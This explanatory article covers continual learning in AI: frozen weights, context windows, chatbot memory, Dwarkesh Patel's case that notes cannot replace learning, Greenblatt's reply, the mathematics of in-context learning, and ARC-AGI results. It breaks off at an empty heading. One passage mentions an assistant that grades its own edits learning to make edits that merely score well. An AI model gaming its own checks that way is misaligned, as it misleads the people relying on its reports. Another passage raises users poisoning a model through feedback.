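# Continual learning in AI: whether models can learn on the job, and whether general intelligence requires it

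## What is continual learning, and how do today's models learn?

In continual learning, an AI system gains lasting knowledge and skills from experience while it is in use, without losing abilities it already had. People learn this way at work all the time. Most commercial AI models do it poorly or not at all, because their developers stop training them before release, and nothing that happens in one session changes the model that begins the next. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 news article, many researchers regard this limitation as a big obstacle to general-purpose AI, and some as the biggest. General-purpose AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ.

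### Weights and training

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function made up of many simple units. Each connection between two units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the other. Together, the weights store what the model has learned. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

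The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them by gradient descent. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The ship sailed at dawn", and the model, after the first four words, gives "dawn" a probability of 0.02. A formula for the error, the loss, turns that probability into a score: usually its negative logarithm, here about 3.9. The training program then works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. Every weight then moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

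new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. After this step the model might give "dawn" a probability of 0.021. Each step changes the model very little, so training a large model takes an enormous number of steps.

Developers usually train models in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a vast collection of text, which gives it most of its general knowledge. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds that scored well more likely. All training after pretraining is called post-training, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article about the international scientific report of that name, attributes a growing share of recent improvement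 to it. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field, that a new round of post-training can erode what earlier rounds established, so developers encounter forgetting even before they release a model.

Developers normally freeze a model's weights at deployment, when people start using it. A speaker at the AI Engineer World's Fair (2026) described how data go into an offline training process and a frozen checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, comes out. One good reason for freezing the weights is that users of a chatbot typically share one set, so a lesson from one conversation would reach everybody. If every piece of feedback changed the weights, as Transformer notes, malicious users could easily make a model racist, and enough well-meaning ones would probably wear away its original training. Continual fine-tuning also takes a lot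 of computation, and developers have no reliable way to undo its errors, according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026). The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that safety tests from before release may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning afterwards.

Companies release new versions of their models, and users' conversations can contribute to the training. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has the relevant setting on. What a user types may therefore influence the weights of a later model, along with a great deal of other data. This is much slower and less direct than an assistant applying a user's correction the next day.

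### The context window and chatbot "memory"

A frozen model can still use new information if that information is in its context window. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 2,500 pages by the page's estimate that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages.

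Models often do a task better when the context window contains examples of it or feedback on earlier attempts. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the weights. Language models now usually use it for few-shot learning, which means learning a new task from a handful of examples. But a new conversation starts with a fresh window. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes current systems as having two very large memories, the knowledge from training and the context window, with no pathway between them.

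Chatbots' "memory" features use text to work around the gap. ChatGPT's began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes, which the system wrote mostly when given a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a new version, says that the list missed anything users hadn't told it to save and that the notes became outdated. Since April 2025, a background process that the company calls dreaming has gone through past chats to compile a picture of the user. The 2026 version also revises entries as time passes, so that a planned trip becomes a past one. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes Claude's memory as a set of topics that the user can open, correct or delete. Claude can also search old chats and bring relevant passages into the current one.

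Both products store information that the system can bring into a later conversation. This is a form of external memory, the general term for notes, files or databases that a model writes and later reads back into its context window. Such memory has improved quickly. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall in OpenAI's tests rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Adherence matters more for learning on the job, because a worker has to follow standing instructions reliably, and 71.3% is still too low for that.

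### An editor's corrections, Monday to Friday

People arguing about whether AI "can learn" often conflate three abilities that are separate in practice. Suppose that on Monday a magazine editor asks an AI assistant to copy-edit an article. The magazine writes "per cent" as two words, italicizes ship names and omits the comma before the last item of a list unless the sentence would be ambiguous without it. The assistant gets these wrong on the first page, and the editor corrects it.

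With **learning within the task**, the assistant should apply the editor's corrections to the remaining pages. The corrections are still in the context window, so in-context learning may be enough. Assistants will differ in sample efficiency, which is how much they improve per example or attempt. One might need two corrections to learn a rule, while another needs ten. They will also differ in how well they generalize to cases the editor never marked, such as a quotation from an American report, where "percent" should stay as it is.

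**Keeping the lesson** can be tested only on Friday, when the editor opens a new session with a different article and does not mention style. With frozen weights and no notes, the assistant is back where it was on Monday morning. Notes help only if the assistant wrote down the rule and its exception, the system finds the note, and the model acts on it. A high score on Friday does not prove that this happened, because the assistant may already be a good copy editor. A cleaner test is to run Friday's session twice, once with Monday's experience intact and once with it erased. The gain is the difference between the two scores, so if the assistant gets 85% of the style points right with its experience and 60% without it, the gain is 25 percentage points.

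**Keeping old skills** is the remaining requirement. On Friday, a colleague at an American magazine uses the same assistant and wants "percent" as one word, while somebody else wants a French contract translated. If the developer had taught the house style by changing the weights, either job might now come out worse, possibly much worse. Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. An assistant with frozen weights avoids this because its network doesn't change, but it can have a milder, related problem. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, as external memory grows, searches return irrelevant notes, bad notes accumulate, and lessons from one kind of work interfere with another. For example, Monday's note about "per cent" could lead the assistant to use that spelling in the American article.

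So the assistant can learn quickly on Monday afternoon yet remember none of it on Friday without its notes. The hard part is getting all of this from one system.

### Competing definitions

In 2026, AI safety researchers proposed a definition that fits the editor's case well. An agent (an AI system that acts over many steps, usually with tools) is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. It is an effective one to the extent that the updates happen constantly, it gains useful knowledge and abilities from them efficiently, and it does not catastrophically forget what it could do before. Whether an agent has persistent updates at all is close to a yes-or-no question, but its effectiveness is a matter of degree. The updates may go into the weights, the context, a store of notes, the agent's tools or the program that runs it. By this standard, an assistant that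 writes the house style into a file on Monday already learns continually, though perhaps not very effectively.

Whether a system is learning continually depends largely on whether its changes persist. Hou and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a model that searches longer or samples more answers may solve one problem better, but the system is usually the same afterwards. The distinction also divides forms of test-time training, in which some of a model's weights change while it works on an input. If the system discards those changes when the input ends, nothing carries over to later inputs.

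The older research meaning of "continual learning" is narrower and comes from experiments that trained networks on one task after another. Work in 1989 showed that later updates in this kind of training could overwrite earlier knowledge, and the field grew around that problem. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as learning incrementally from a stream of data whose character changes over time. In the standard set-up, an engineer trains a network on a series of tasks, with little or no access to data from earlier ones, aiming for a low total error across all tasks so far. In the house-style example, the engineer would train the network on magazine A's articles, then B's, then C's, and test it on all three at the end.

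Researchers often score such an experiment by backward transfer. For each task except the last, they subtract the accuracy measured just after training on that task from the accuracy at the end of the whole sequence, then average the results. A negative number means forgetting. If the network falls from 90% to 60% on A and from 88% to 82% on B, backward transfer is −18 points.

A network needs plasticity, so that it can learn from new experience, and stability, so that it keeps what it has already learned. The two can conflict because they depend on the same weights. A change large enough to teach the network something new may damage what it already knows, and a smaller, safer change may teach it nothing. After long training, some networks also gradually become worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity.

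Hou and colleagues find three assumptions in the older usage of "continual learning" that researchers seldom stated: a model learns in a training stage before deployment, it stores what it learns in its weights, and it learns by gradient descent on data that somebody has collected. The editor's assistant may break all three, because it learns while working, may store the lesson as a sentence, and has only a few remarks in the margin as data.

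Treating forgetting as the central problem raises a further difficulty, because models should forget some things. If the magazine drops the hyphen from "e-mail" on Wednesday, an assistant that still follows Monday's rule is wrong. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) calls this failure "catastrophic memorizing" and redefines continual learning as increasing competence as the world changes. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, go further and drop retention as a goal in its own right. Their learner tries to get the highest average reward over an unlimited future with limited computing power, so they don't consider it catastrophic to lose information that never comes up again. A related theoretical paper, *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, reserves the term for settings in which "the best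 agents never stop learning". These definitions better describe what an employer wants, but they are harder to test, because nobody can know on Friday which of Monday's lessons will matter next year.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether notes count. For Transformer, learning is at bottom the thing that happens when a model updates its weights, and a chatbot with a memory feature resembles the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Several papers of 2026 take the opposite view. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* treats memory itself as the place where an agent takes in feedback and refines its strategies, and *Learning on the Job* (2026) pairs a frozen model with an external memory for the same purpose. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of agents on professional work, puts both routes into one formula:

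(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the weights, s is whatever the system keeps outside them, e is the new experience, and U is the procedure that turns experience into a change. In the editor's case, e is Monday's corrections. A frozen assistant with a notebook has the same θ on Friday as on Monday but a different s, whereas fine-tuning changes θ.

The broad usage is more useful for judging a system because a test can settle the result. If an assistant with a notebook passed every Friday test the editor could devise, it would be odd to insist that it had learned nothing. But people who say learning requires a change to the weights have good reason to ask whether notes can carry every kind of skill. A note can record the rule about "per cent", but it may not be able to convey an editor's sense of when a paragraph has gone on too long, which a junior colleague picks up over a year of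 corrections. Only experiments can decide whether any quantity of notes would be enough.

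## Why do critics say that current AI cannot be taught on the job?

The best-known argument that written notes cannot replace learning comes from a June 2025 essay by Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy up the show's automatic transcripts, pick out clips worth posting and help him write essays. These were all short tasks with text as input and output. He rated the models of the time 5 out of 10, but the bigger problem was that they did not improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. He could find no way to get the same improvement from a model, and changing its standing instructions did little. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with the complaint some months later.

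Patel's case amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. To do a whole job well, a worker needs knowledge and skill that come mostly from doing that job in that workplace.
2. A deployed model can carry what it learns from one session to the next only as text.
3. Text cannot hold enough of that knowledge and skill.
4. So a deployed model cannot do a whole job as well as an experienced person, however capable it is on the first day.

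Patel supports the first premise by saying that people are useful at work less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice.

Patel's evidence about text comes from two experiences in 2025. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote the paragraphs and showed it his versions. After that it made good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. He also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can replace a long session with a summary to free up space. Afterwards it would often undo an improvement that he and the agent had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. Chatbots' memory has improved since, but he objects to relying on notes at all.

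### Can notes teach the saxophone?

A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. In his essay, Patel imagines a different method. A student plays until the first mistake, then the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker's music. Patel says no child would learn this way, however often the teacher refined the instructions.

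Patel repeated the analogy in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* in August 2026, after a year of rapid progress in AI. In the new version, the students write the notes themselves, which is closer to what AI agents now do. He argues that even with an infinite line of students, no text would let the next one play proficiently on the first try. He expects the same of many workplace skills, and doubts that AI can do whole jobs as competently as people while it can pass only text files from session to session.

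Philosophers have debated a similar point since 1949, when Gilbert Ryle separated knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of an instructor who points to a swimmer and says, truthfully, that you could swim that way too. You now know a fact about how to swim, but you might still not know how to swim. In Ryle's words, "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated". His opponents answer that know-how is knowledge of facts, held in a practical form. Pavese, one of them, compares this form to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the system can already carry out.

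Pavese's comparison suggests a test for Patel's analogy. Written instructions should work when the reader can already perform every step. A beginner on the saxophone cannot yet control breath and lips, and so cannot carry out the instructions. A language model can already draft, calculate, search and write code, so a note often only has to specify which of these to do and when. Notes should fail for skills that nobody can break into steps the model can already perform.

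Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, tried something close to Patel's scheme with people. They put 80 participants in ten chains of eight. Each person had two lives in each of ten unfamiliar video games, then edited the message from the previous player and passed it on. Later players got further, and in most games the chains improved about as quickly per life as people who played alone with unlimited lives. The most helpful messages described how objects behaved or what to do. In some games, however, results varied sharply from one player to the next, probably because people differed in video-game skill, especially in games that required fast typing on the keyboard, and the messages couldn't pass on dexterity. Simulated players in *Language and Experience* (2025) also improved over ten generations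 of messages, with occasional setbacks. Some messages described one of two workable strategies and steered later players away from the other.

Liu ran a similar test on AI agents in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (November 2026). Liu built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules, such as a machine whose lamps show how to set its dials. An agent scored from 0 to 5 in each life. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one life each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. The starting situation changed every time, so a memorized route was useless.

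All six models learned less in the chain. After eight lives, the chain had usually reached the level of the single agent after about four. With GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the test, agents in the second half of the chain reached the goal in 65% of lives, against 82% for the single agent over the same lives. Liu then varied the set-up to find the cause, using the ten worlds where each model lost most:

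- **Full record, new agent.** Agents that received the complete record of earlier lives did about as well as the agent that had lived through them.
- **Full record for the note-writer only.** When the writer could read the whole record, but the next agent still got only 300 characters, the two strongest models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss.

Most of the damage to the stronger models therefore came from writing summaries of summaries. A player might leave out an observation it couldn't interpret, and the next player then couldn't combine it with new evidence. Patel had a similar problem with Claude Code, when the summary dropped a reason that mattered later. But the experiment also counts against the strongest reading of Patel's analogy. With a correct note from the designer, every model averaged at least 4.61 out of 5, compared with 2.21 or less without one. For knowledge of this kind,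 a newcomer with the right text can succeed on the first try. However, Liu deliberately chose worlds whose rules fit in 300 characters, so the results don't cover skills that people cannot put into words.

Office work includes both kinds. A note can record who approves an invoice, which client dislikes phone calls or why a strange-looking line of code must stay. In a 2025 reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggested putting such reasons in code comments, where the model would see them before making a change. For the essays, he suggested giving the model a collection of Patel's earlier corrections at the start of each session. This is a good answer to part of the complaint. Examples help a beginner on the saxophone much less, but they can convey a writing style that nobody has managed to describe. In Patel's own sessions, four rewritten paragraphs taught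 the model something that his instructions had not.

Mowshowitz also pointed out that a user can send the same "student" back in as often as necessary, with software tools and far longer notes. He was confident that he could eventually program a robot to play the saxophone. In that case, though, the programmer would have done most of the learning.

The analogy works best for judgment that people develop slowly from the consequences of their decisions, such as knowing when to press a client and when to wait. In the 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel writes that a model would need to learn, for example, how a particular organization's parts fit together, how to work with the people there and which mistakes are common. A good handbook would cover some of this, but how much it would leave out probably varies a great deal from job to job.

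### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, replied to Patel soon after the 2025 essay appeared. He agreed that learning on the job is very useful and also doubted that AI would automate most white-collar work without further progress. But he disagreed that a model's lessons have to stay in text, because developers could use reinforcement learning to put them into the weights.

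Patel had considered this and found it unpromising. His editors improved without anyone building a training environment for each part of their work, and he thought a model would find it very hard to turn general feedback into practice problems for itself. Greenblatt thought that reinforcement learning could work much more like human learning. In his view, people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly, either because a colleague tells them or because they judge the result themselves, and their brains then make an adjustment similar to a reinforcement learning update. A developer could train a model on both kinds of feedback. For example, if a magazine editor restored three sentences that an AI assistant had cut, training could make similar cuts less likely.

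Greenblatt named two reasons why this worked worse for AI in June 2025:

- **Checking its own work.** A model has to judge its results correctly even when training rewards it for a favorable judgment. Otherwise an assistant that grades its own edits may learn to make edits that merely get good grades.
- **Sample efficiency.** A junior editor can learn a lot from one restored sentence by working out why it mattered. A model learns much less from each example, which is a serious handicap when feedback is rare.

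He called these differences quantitative and said that AI was improving on both. People discussing his reply found little public evidence that reinforcement learning itself was becoming more sample-efficient, though companies had strong reasons to make it so. Even a quantitative gap can make a system unusable. If an assistant needed 10,000 corrections to learn a preference and its editor made ten a week, it would take about 19 years to learn that preference.

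Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, and that companies just hadn't made this easy to use. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had said something similar shortly before in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI*, an interview Patel published. Douglas suspected that models would become incredibly good at whatever Patel wanted if they had a training loop built for the podcast, but users had no way to set one up. He also explained why such a loop is hard to build. When Claude's code was 90% right, he sometimes closed the suggestion and copied the parts he needed, and a system that counted this as a rejection would wrongly learn that the code was bad.

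Greenblatt's other main objection was that Patel gave learning too much importance. He thought other weaknesses held AI back on most useful tasks, though perhaps not on podcast editing. In June 2025, AI agents working alone on software could not match people who had three hours for the task, and he thought the usual reason was that the agents were confused or bad at acting over many steps. That three-hour limit is now out of date. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on some software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. He expected 90% reliability only on such tasks that take people hours or days.

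This progress supports Greenblatt's diagnosis for software, because agents became far more capable there even though developers still normally froze the agents' weights at deployment. It is weaker evidence for podcast editing, where nobody can run an automatic test for whether an audience will enjoy a clip. As models get better at everything else, poor learning on the job may become the main limit in more occupations.

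Greenblatt expected developers to make up for poor sample efficiency with many training environments, a lot of computation and far more data than any person sees, since one model can learn a skill once for all its copies. He thought AI would probably automate AI research before it learned on the job as efficiently as the best people. He estimated that the human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime and expected training runs to soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. If AI could match the best human learners with no more computation than the brain uses, companies would already have enough computing power for vastly superhuman systems. His forecast therefore assumes that AI will remain less sample-efficient or will need more computation for each example.

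He also thought it very plausible that better continual learning would come from extending in-context learning, without closely imitating human learning. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, objected more generally to Patel's wish to make language models more like people.

### Could collected data replace learning on the job?

Douglas and his Anthropic colleague Trenton Bricken took a different view of automation in the 2025 interview with Patel. Bricken said white-collar tasks should be automated within five years, even if AI progress stopped completely and developers had to teach models every task separately, because the work is so valuable and the data are easy enough to collect. Douglas agreed that existing algorithms were sufficient, given enough of the right data, and that the cost would be trivial next to the salaries involved. Recordings of people's screens could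 teach the basic steps, and reinforcement learning could then reward the result of a longer job, such as a working website that people like.

On this plan, a model would learn the job before starting it. Bricken argued that people need a lot of teaching too, and that somebody opening Photoshop for the first time would probably look for a demonstration. Mowshowitz noted that many employees are not profitable for years, and that an American doctor needs four years of medical school and then a residency. He argued that a company that put comparable effort into training a model for one job might get much better results than Patel did.

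In his June 2025 essay, Patel answered that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He accepted that AI would take over many tasks, but distinguished tasks from jobs. Claude 4 Opus could rewrite his transcripts, yet he still paid a person to do it, because the person learned what he liked. In his 2026 essay, he added that shared training cannot include the details of every workplace. He also pointed to work that offers few chances to practice, such as winning a court case or building a business, where the result may take years and nobody can repeat the attempt a thousand times.

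Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI that is superhuman at AI research would get around the shortage of data by inventing a far more sample-efficient algorithm. That may well happen, but it doesn't support Bricken and Douglas's claim, which assumed that algorithms would stop improving.

Progress did not stop, so nobody can test the claim directly, and its five years run until 2030. Employment figures offer a rough check on how far automation has gone, though with better models than either side was discussing. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. Experienced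 workers showed no comparable gap. According to a commentary from the think tank AEI, the researchers suggest that young workers bring mostly book learning, which AI can copy quickly, while older ones rely more on practical judgment and workplace know-how. That fits Patel's account of what models lack, although employers may also find it easier to stop hiring beginners than to dismiss experienced staff.

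## How well do models learn a new task from a few examples?

In Patel's essay-writing sessions, four rewritten paragraphs were enough to improve a model's suggestions. Researchers first demonstrated this kind of learning on a large scale in 2020 with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. Until then, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it on thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues instead left GPT-3's weights unchanged and put a description of the task and typically 10 to 100 solved examples in its context window, followed by a new case.

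How much examples helped GPT-3 depended on the task. It got 34% of three-digit additions right with only a description of the task and 80% with examples. On trivia questions, examples raised accuracy only from 64% to 71%, presumably because they can't supply a missing fact. When GPT-3 had to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance even with examples. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, it scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. That was slightly above the 69.0 scored by BERT, an older model fine-tuned on far more data, but well below the 89.0 scored by the best fine-tuned system.

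### How examples can act like a change to the weights

Attention is the part of a language model that lets earlier text influence its prediction of the next token. For each earlier token, the model uses its frozen weights to compute two lists of numbers: a key k, which works like a label, and a value v, which holds the content to pass on. It also computes a query q for the current position, which works like a search term. The dot product k·q (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) measures how well a key fits the query.

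In the simplest version, linear attention, the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its fit:

output = Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

The right-hand side is the same sum with q taken outside the brackets. The brackets now contain a matrix W, a grid of numbers that depends only on the examples. An ordinary layer of weights also multiplies its input by a matrix, so the examples have in effect given the model a temporary extra layer.

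Now suppose that a programmer trains a layer W by gradient descent to turn each key into its value. The error on each pair is vᵢ − Wkᵢ, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. One step with learning rate η changes W by

η Σ (vᵢ − Wkᵢ)kᵢᵀ

If W starts at zero, the errors equal the values, and the step produces η Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ. With η = 1, this is the matrix in linear attention.

For example, suppose the hidden rule is "double the first number, triple the second, and add the results". One example has key (1, 0) and value 2, and another has key (0, 1) and value 3. For the query (2, 1), the right answer is 7.

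- **Attention:** 2 × (1×2 + 0×1) + 3 × (0×2 + 1×1) = 4 + 3 = 7.
- **One gradient step:** W = 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3), and applying W to the query gives 2×2 + 3×1 = 7.

Adding another example that obeys the rule, with key (1, 1) and value 5, makes the answer wrong. Attention adds 5 × 3 = 15, which raises the output from 7 to 22. The gradient step gives W = (7, 8), which also outputs 22. The step is now too large because the new key overlaps with the others. With η = 1/3 the answer would be 7.33, and a second step would bring it to 7.22. A single layer of linear attention therefore learns crudely, though a network with many layers can do something like several steps.

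Most large language models differ from this setup. They generally use softmax attention, which turns the fits into positive fractions that add up to 1. These fractions depend on the query in a way that no single matrix W can reproduce for every query. The models also have many layers with other computations in between, and the early layers must identify the examples in raw text.

The evidence that real models learn in context by gradient descent is mixed. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2023) found that small networks trained on problems like the one above behaved very much as if they were taking gradient steps. But when Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient descent in pretrained language models, the order of the examples affected the two differently. *Learning Without Training* (Dherin et al., 2025) showed more generally that,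 in a simplified version of a standard block of layers, the context has the same effect as a small change to the weights of the layer after attention. "Implicit weight update" is therefore a reasonable description of in-context learning, but it doesn't mean that the model runs ordinary training internally.

Examples may also improve a model's answers without teaching it a new task. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, and accuracy on many classification tasks barely fell. The examples had mostly shown the model which familiar task to do. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that larger models could follow examples with swapped labels, such as "negative" for favorable film reviews, while smaller models tended to stick to the usual meanings. To distinguish learning from recognition, testers need tasks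 that the model cannot already know.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed such a test in 2019 in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, given what the learner already knew and how much practice it had. In a much simplified form:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

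By this definition, a chess program that needs ten million games to reach a given rating is less intelligent than one that needs a hundred games, even though they play equally well.

Each task in Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, shows the solver a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual competition. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder rules, which take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The best competition entry scored 24% that year. In 2026 the winner scored 91.25%, according to the news article *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

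Some of the progress on these grids probably came from practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, explains that a company could generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train a model on them. The foundation believes this has happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of integers and didn't mention ARC or colors. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC assigns to those numbers. Chollet's formula includes such practice in the denominator, but a percentage score doesn't account for it.

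### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, has 135 small games, 25 of them public. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and plan how to achieve it. The first level is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. To keep cultural knowledge from helping, the designers used no letters, numbers or recognizable objects such as keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". They did assume a basic grasp of objects, shapes, simple physics and the idea that some things pursue goals.

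An AI's score for a level is (h/a)², capped at 115%, where h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the number the AI takes. An AI that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Thinking and internal calculations do not count as actions. Later levels count for more, and the total score cannot exceed 100%.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how 458 members of the public set the human baseline at a testing center in San Francisco. Each person could attempt a game only once. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two testers finished each one. Individual testers often failed. On the public games, they finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, while only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. The baseline for a level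 is the median number of actions among only the people who completed it.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best AI model scored 0.5% on it. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in May, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and almost 100% for GPT-6 in September.

Scores depended heavily on how the testers connected the model to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public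 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard set-up so that companies' models can be compared fairly, The Decoder reported. It now publishes results for both set-ups. In the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" also preserves its hidden reasoning. The scores below are for games that ARC Prize keeps private. Faisal reported the standard scores in December for every model except GPT-6 Astra, and the other figures come from ARC Prize.

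| Model | Standard set-up | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter makes the comparison with people fairer, because human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Deleting a model's reasoning deletes part of what it has learned about the game. ARC Prize defends the standard set-up by arguing that future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. That ability is closer to what Patel's critics and defenders were arguing about.

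ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that a model that understands a game's mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a person, so the main difficulty is reaching that understanding. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. An agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) showed the same pattern on the public games. It typically needed 77% as many actions as people on the levels it cleared, but failed to clear 40 of the 183 levels.

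AI still costs more than human testers. The best GPT-6 Astra run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they finished. It estimated that the energy a tester's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. But cheaper AI systems are catching up. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available model running on a single graphics processor for nine hours. The agents tested guesses a few actions at a time and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, although one of the submissions used weights from earlier reinforcement learning.

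Counting only actions favors a player that can do a lot of calculation between moves. In *Schema* (2026), Claude Fable 5 wrote programs that reproduced each game's behavior and used them to plan its moves. It finished all 25 public games with 57% as many actions as humans took in total. ARC Prize's human testers had no software, or even a scratch pad. ARC Prize also warns against treating results on the public games as progress towards AGI, since developers can design their systems around those games.

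People seem to explore somewhat differently from AI models. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) asked 64 people to think aloud as they played and compared 144 successful attempts with 250 runs by AI models. Both groups often tested hypotheses, but people tried things without a definite idea more often than the models did. That may use up actions, but it could help in a less orderly world, where the right hypothesis is not among the first few that come to mind.

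### Do people generalize better?

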